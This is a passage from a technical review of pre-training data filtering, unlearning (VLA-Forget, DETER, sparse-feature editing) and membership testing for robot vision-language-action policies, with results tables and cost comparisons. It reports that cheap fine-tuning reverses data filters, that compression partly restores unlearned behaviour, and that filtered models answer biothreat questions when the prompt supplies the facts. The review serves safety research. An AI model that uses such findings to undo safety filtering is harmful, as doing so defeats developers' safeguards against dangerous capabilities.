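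Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the pre-training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out either whole documents or single tokens. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered baseline. Token-filtered models needed 13 times as many tokens for this as models treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's representation of a subject. Document-filtered models needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU models, so filtering before pre-training doesn't always have a large advantage.

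The closest robot equivalent of removing tokens is cutting a few seconds out of a demonstration. Rathi and Radford also tried keeping the medical tokens in the input but excluding them from the loss. This is like giving dangerous frames a weight of 0 while a policy with a memory still receives them as input. Restoring the knowledge then took 3 times as many tokens as after unlearning, compared with 13 times when the tokens were removed. If robot policies behave the same way, it's better to hide the frames from the input as well.

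Filtering is less durable when the removed data is easy to get. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This lowered performance on those proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 for anyone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues say the text they used for their attack and its related tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

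A developer can also act during pre-training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting those documents. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. That is a twentyfold improvement over filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the number of tokens used in pre-training.

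All four experiments measured how hard it is to add missing knowledge to a model. A developer who has trained a robot on bad data instead needs to remove what the model learned from it, so these results support filtering only indirectly.

### Why a motor habit may differ from a fact

A particular laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model can't easily work it out from the rest. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some virus families from the training data had little effect on how well a mid-sized model handled the others. Dangerous movements are much harder to separate from safe ones, which is why HazardArena's policies could complete dangerous tasks after fine-tuning on safe tasks alone. Filtering can therefore make a dangerous movement less likely, but it can't remove a robot's ability to perform it.

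O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities that require no precise facts, such as a tendency to write toxic text. They tested language models whose developers had filtered toxic material out of the training data. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. A dangerous motor habit seems closer to a propensity than to knowledge, though nobody has repeated the comparison with robots.

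Ignorance of filtered material is also less useful in a robot than in a language model. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model pre-trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many ordinary questions. They suggest that refusing was easier to learn because the model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A VLA normally outputs an action for every frame, including frames unlike anything in its training data. Unless other training has taught it to stop, it will probably make the most similar movement it has learned.

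Habits may be easier to change than knowledge, but only if the later training covers the situations where they occur. Suppose a pre-trained policy reaches across a moving saw blade in 2% of cases. Fine-tuning on many recordings of people waiting for the blade to stop should bring that close to zero, but fine-tuning on towel folding won't, because that data contains no saws. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pre-trained VLAs retain earlier learning well when they train on new tasks. This helps preserve useful skills, but bad habits may persist just as well.

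### Editing a trained robot policy

Unlearning methods try to remove a chosen behaviour directly. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, applied one to OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers trained on 970,000 real-robot demonstrations. Their method sorts examples into three groups: behaviour to remove ($D_f$, the forget set), behaviour to keep ($D_r$), and scenes that look like the forget set but where the model should act as before ($D_m$). It minimises

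$$L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_{\text{feat}}L_{\text{feat}}-\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}}-\lambda_m L_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

With $p_\theta$ for the edited model's predictions and $p_0$ for the original's, the terms are:

- $L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\Vert p_\theta)]$, the error on actions $y$ that the model should keep, plus a penalty for drifting from its old predictions.
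- $L_{\text{feat}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_r\cup D_m}[\lVert h^V_\theta-h^V_0\rVert^2+\gamma\lVert h^P_\theta-h^P_0\rVert^2]$, the change in internal features, where $h^V$ comes from the image encoder and $h^P$ from the projector, which passes image features to the language model.
- $L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta,y)]$, the error on the actions to forget. The minus sign in the objective means that training increases it.
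- $L_{\text{mismatch}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\Vert p_0)]$, the distance from the old predictions on the forget set, which training also increases.

CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the recorded action. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The edit starts with the image encoder, then moves to the projector and finally to the upper layers that produce actions.

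| Method | Forgetting score | Retention score | Accuracy lost on retained actions | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 | 83 | 28 points | 68% | 17% |
| SalUn | 89 | 88 | 26 points | 71% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 93 | 60 | 45 points | 40% | 5% |
| NPO | 90 | 88 | 23 points | 74% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 | 91 | 21 points | 78% | 5% |

SSD and SalUn mainly change the weights that matter most for the data being forgotten, and NPO is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. VLA-Forget matches gradient ascent on forgetting and keeps almost twice as much task success. But the results tables have no row for the unedited model, so readers can't tell how much the edit reduced task success. Accuracy on the retained actions fell by 21 points from the original.

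Part of the unwanted behaviour also returns when someone compresses the model to run on a robot's own computer. Storing the weights with 4 bits each lowered VLA-Forget's forgetting score from 93 to 88 and raised safety violations from 5% to 8%. In a model treated with gradient ascent, the same compression raised violations from 5% to 16%. A developer should therefore test the compressed version too. Ranjan and Polyzou state that their method is approximate and doesn't provide certified erasure.

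The bench-saw example shows why gradient ascent does so much damage. Suppose 98% of frames show a hand keeping still, and 2% show a 30 cm reach towards the blade. If the developer wants the policy to forget the reach and gives it a weight of $\lambda$, the loss for a predicted movement $x$ is

$$0.98\,x^2-0.02\,\lambda\,(x-30)^2,$$

which is lowest at

$$x=-\frac{0.6\,\lambda}{0.98-0.02\,\lambda}.$$

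A policy trained without the bad frames would keep the hand still, but with $\lambda=1$ the hand moves 0.6 cm away from the blade. With $\lambda=25$, it jumps back 31 cm. At $\lambda=49$ and above, the loss has no minimum, so training would keep increasing the movement. "Not this action" is a poor instruction for a robot because it doesn't specify what to do instead.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, had more success with a specific fault, in which a policy closes the gripper on empty air and then carries on as if it were holding the object. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a policy's internal activity into individual features. They picked five features linked to this failure and five linked to success, then trained the policy to weaken the first five and strengthen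 the other five.

Averaged over OpenVLA and π0.5, the feature method cut the share of simulated runs with the fault from 55.0% to 33.5% and raised the share that succeeded without it from 27.5% to 52.2%. The policies kept 89% of their previously good behaviour. Plain gradient ascent cut OpenVLA's overall success from 26% to 0% and π0.5's from 41.9% to 4.8%. In 50 runs on a real arm, the feature method raised fault-free success by an average of 20 percentage points.

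This is good evidence that a developer can partly repair a motor habit after pre-training, without knowing which demonstrations caused it, or whether any did. But the method learns from the policy's own failures, so the policy has to fail first. That's acceptable when the failure is a missed grasp, but if it involves a hand near a blade, a developer would have to produce it in simulation or with harmless substitutes.

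### Comparing an edited policy with a retrained one

The natural way to judge a repaired policy is to compare it with one retrained without the bad demonstrations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a real robot arm in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. They recorded 130 demonstrations of moving a cup. In 30 of them, the arm released the cup in the wrong place and it toppled, a structural error much like an early release. The researchers then tried several ways of repairing policies trained on all 130.

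The most effective edit for ACT, a small imitation-learning model, redirected the policy at the point where the good and bad demonstrations diverge, by training it towards the action from a similar good demonstration. The edited policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and the retrained one in 20 of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet at the point of divergence, the edited policy's full 50-step plan had moved about three quarters of the way towards those of retrained policies, and the 25 steps that the robot would carry out before planning again had moved only about a quarter of the way. π0.5 also succeeded in 18 of 20 trials after fine-tuning on the good demonstrations, although its actions had moved only 4.6% of the way.

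A robot can do its task well while its policy still differs clearly from one that never saw the bad data. That may be good enough when the risk is a misplaced cup, but 20 trials provide very little evidence of how the policy would handle a rare danger in a slightly different scene.

Li and colleagues left out random errors that average to zero, because ordinary fine-tuning handles those better than unlearning does. They also trained only a small add-on to π0.5 and kept the pre-trained model fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how to remove what a model learned from its pre-training data.

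### What a model remembers about its training data

A membership test checks whether a particular demonstration was in the training set. A model usually has a lower loss on data it trained on, so an auditor can compare its loss on the suspect demonstrations with its loss on similar ones outside its training set. The test perfectly separated the 30 bad demonstrations from the comparison ones, with an AUROC of 1.000, both for the unedited ACT policy and after the redirecting edit. For retrained policies the average AUROC was 0.639, which is above the chance level of 0.5 because the test used so few demonstrations.

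Gradient ascent had the opposite effect. At one setting it lowered the AUROC to 0.650, almost the value for retrained policies, but moved the policy's actions further from theirs. At a stronger setting, the policy's loss on the bad demonstrations reached 1.83 times that of a retrained policy, and an auditor could tell from that alone that someone had edited the model. Li and colleagues also compared the edited ACT policies with 19 retrained ones on actions and memory together, and found that every edited policy was more unusual than all 19.

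*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes between testing a single frame, with its instruction and action, and testing a whole demonstration. A whole demonstration should be easier to detect because small differences add up. If the loss on a training frame is lower by $\delta$ standard deviations on average, the AUROC for the mean of $n$ independent frames is

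$$\Phi\big(\delta\sqrt{n/2}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta=0.2$, a single frame gives 0.56, barely better than guessing, while 64 frames, the number that Li and colleagues averaged, give 0.87. Frames from one demonstration resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller.

A successful membership test shows that a model has kept a trace of someone's recording, but not that anyone can recover the picture. World-action models therefore still need the separate check for real faces and documents in the images they predict.

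### The case for keeping bad data

Physical Intelligence pre-trained its π0 model on a broad set of demonstrations of mixed quality and then fine-tuned it on a small set of the best ones. The argument for this recipe is that mediocre demonstrations contain mistakes and recoveries that perfect ones don't, so the robot can learn to recover from mistakes during pre-training and to work efficiently during fine-tuning.

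Developers can keep bad actions in the training data without making the robot repeat them, if they label the data. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, gives the policy a label during training that marks an action as better or worse than expected, in both pre-training and task-specific training. A later model, π0.7, uses labels for quality, speed and mistakes. When the robot is working, the developer supplies the labels for good behaviour.

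Yan and colleagues ran the most direct robot experiment so far on how to handle weak demonstrations in pre-training. They used 5,000 simulated demonstrations by volunteers, some of whom hesitated or made detours. They scored each demonstration by the share of its time steps that made progress, sorted the scores into five grades and added each demonstration's grade to its instruction. After pre-training, they fine-tuned every model on the same 354 demonstrations and tested it 1,200 times on 24 tasks. The table's success rates for models trained with grades are calculated from the relative gains they report.

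| Pre-training on the 5,000 demonstrations | SmolVLA | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| All, without grades | 5.1% | 25.8% | 57.4% |
| All, with grades | 8.8% | 27.8% | 58.0% |

Grades clearly helped SmolVLA, though its success rate remained very low. The gains for X-VLA and π0.5 were small enough to be chance, with 1,200 trials per model. For these faults at least, pre-training on the ungraded, imperfect demonstrations had a far larger effect on those two models than grading did.

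The experiment doesn't settle whether to filter or to label. In all four matched comparisons, X-VLA did better when the researchers discarded the weaker half of the data than when they kept all of it and labelled it with grades. SmolVLA did better with grades. The results also depended on the score used to select data. Selecting short stretches of action by one progress measure gave X-VLA 2.6 points more than a random selection of the same size, while another measure gave it 3.0 points less. None of these models learned robot control from a full-scale corpus during the experiment, and π0.5 started from a version already trained on DROID.

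Experiments on language models provide another argument for keeping bad data. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two from 2025, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Kenneth Li and colleagues, in which toxic text was removed before pre-training. After safety training, models trained on the filtered text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. A proposed explanation is that a model has to learn what toxic text is before it can learn to avoid it. A robot may similarly need to see a spinning blade to learn to wait for it to stop.

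Rathi and Radford's results suggest that it also matters how much data is removed at a time. When trained to refuse medical questions, their model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often, while the model with individual tokens removed learned to tell the two apart. This is an argument for removing only the dangerous moments from a robot's training data and keeping the rest of each scene.

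The case for keeping bad data has limits, though. Labelling bad clips requires the same detector as filtering them out. If a safety judge misses one of the two people who reach across the blade, that clip gets the label "good". A policy that samples its actions and has learned to behave well on request then still reaches across in 1 of 99 cases, as it would if the detected clip had been deleted. Yan and colleagues' grades also measure progress, so a quick reach past the blade could earn a high grade. The argument applies only to behaviour, because a frozen camera feed shows no recovery, and in most tasks a customer's face teaches the robot nothing that a blurred one doesn't.

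### What filtering can't reach

Cleaning robot data doesn't change a VLA's web-trained image encoder and language model. Ranjan and Polyzou got a forgetting score of 93 when they edited all the parts of OpenVLA together, 90 when they edited only the language model, and 85 when they edited only the image encoder. Editing only the image encoder also allowed more than twice as many safety violations as the full edit. Unwanted behaviour therefore seems to involve several parts of the model, including ones that a developer may have taken ready-made from another company.

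A filtered model can also act on information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Similarly, an instruction to a robot can name a dangerous goal that never appeared in the robot's training data, so filtering doesn't replace refusal training or a separate safety check.

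### Comparing the costs

The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. If retraining is the only complete repair, filtering saves computing on average once the chance that it prevents a retraining run is above 0.83%. A large corpus that nobody has checked easily meets this condition. However, the 0.83% figure is for text, and video takes more computing to check. It also leaves out human reviewers, who may well cost more than the computing.

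Editing a model takes much less compute than retraining it. Ranjan and Polyzou's edit of OpenVLA took 60 training steps. If the fault affects one habit and the developer can accept an approximate repair, editing the model can take less work than searching hundreds of thousands of hours of data for the cause. Retraining takes more work than filtering the data beforehand, but not every edit does.

Editing a trained policy adds testing work. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 trials without a dangerous reach to show that the rate of such reaches is probably below 1%. A policy trained on filtered data needs the same test, because the filter will have missed something. But an edit can also damage unrelated skills, so the developer has to test those again.

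Filtering mistakes also take work to fix. If the filter misses a dangerous clip, the developer is back to repairing or retraining the model. If it removes useful footage, the work needed to restore it depends on whether the files still exist. If they do, a short training run may be enough. Maiwald and colleagues found that a model could catch up on missing data this way, though its performance on the other proteins became slightly worse. Nobody has measured how well this works with robot demonstrations. Deleted footage has to be recorded again, which is another reason to keep removed footage in the restricted store.

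### Personal data and late withdrawals

The case for filtering before pre-training is strongest for footage that a company had no right to use. The people in it can be harmed when an annotator watches the video or a stranger downloads it, and no change to a model, even perfect unlearning, can undo that harm.

Early filtering doesn't help, however, when someone gives valid consent and withdraws it after training. The developer was right to keep the recording when checking the corpus, and deleting the files later doesn't change the existing model. If an edited model behaved like those of Li and colleagues, an auditor could still tell that the person's demonstrations had been in the training set, so the developer shouldn't describe the edit as erasure. How much the law requires probably depends on whether anyone could extract personal data from the model.

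A developer can prepare for withdrawals by training separate models on separate parts of the data, so that a request affects only one model. Ranjan and Polyzou note that this method, called SISA, requires changes to the original training. It also fits poorly with pre-training, which aims to train one model on all the data together.

### How faults spread

The claim that faults spread is logically sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. If a camera has drifted, every hand position calculated from its video is wrong, and so are the action labels, normalisation statistics and quality scores that depend on those positions. A developer that corrects the camera angles first does each calculation once, while one that finds the fault after training has to redo them all and then repair the model.

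When *DETER*'s classifier mistakes a useful document for a medical one, the model doesn't see that document in ordinary training. If the document also ends up among the negative examples, training also teaches the model to get it wrong. Glarou and Jaggi identify this risk but don't measure it. A robot developer who uses rejected demonstrations as examples of what to avoid would face the same problem.

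Faults can also pass from a pre-trained model to the models adapted from it. Suppose a company adapts one model to 20 different robots and then finds a dangerous habit. Repairing the original doesn't change the 20 copies. Each copy may need its own edit, and at 300 trials each, the safety tests alone come to 6,000 trials. If customers have downloaded the model, the company can't be sure of finding every copy. However, fine-tuning each copy on good data may correct some faults, such as a constant offset in the labels.

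### Which faults can wait

| Fault | Can a developer repair it later? | How | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in actions | Yes, mostly | Fine-tune on clean demonstrations | A short training run |
| Constant label offset or wrong axes | Probably, but untested | Correct the labels and continue training | New labels for the affected data, and perhaps a new pre-training run |
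| Frozen or missing images | Probably, but untested | Fine-tune with working cameras | New demonstrations, and tests with moved objects |
| The same wrong action in many demonstrations | Largely | Redirect the policy towards good actions | A short edit, but traces of the bad data remain |
| Carrying on after a failed grasp | Partly | Weaken the internal features linked to the failure | Labelled test runs, and a third of runs still show the fault |
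| Dangerous motion | Partly | Fine-tune on safe behaviour in the same scenes, or unlearn | Possible damage to other skills, and many safety trials |
| Semantic hazard | Largely, and filtering alone can't prevent it | Add refusal demonstrations and a separate safety check | New data, and weak protection against unfamiliar hazards |
| Footage used without the right to do so | Only in the model, not for people already exposed | Delete the files and retrain | A full pre-training run, and copies that others keep |
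| Consent withdrawn after training | Only by retraining | Delete the files and leave the person out of the next run | The current model keeps what it learned |
| Useful footage removed by mistake | Probably, if the files still exist | Continue training with the footage restored | Under 80 dollars of computing for a protein model, unknown for robots |
| Harmful associations from web training | Partly, and filtering robot data doesn't reach them | Edit the model or choose another starting model | Side effects of the edit, or a new pre-training run |
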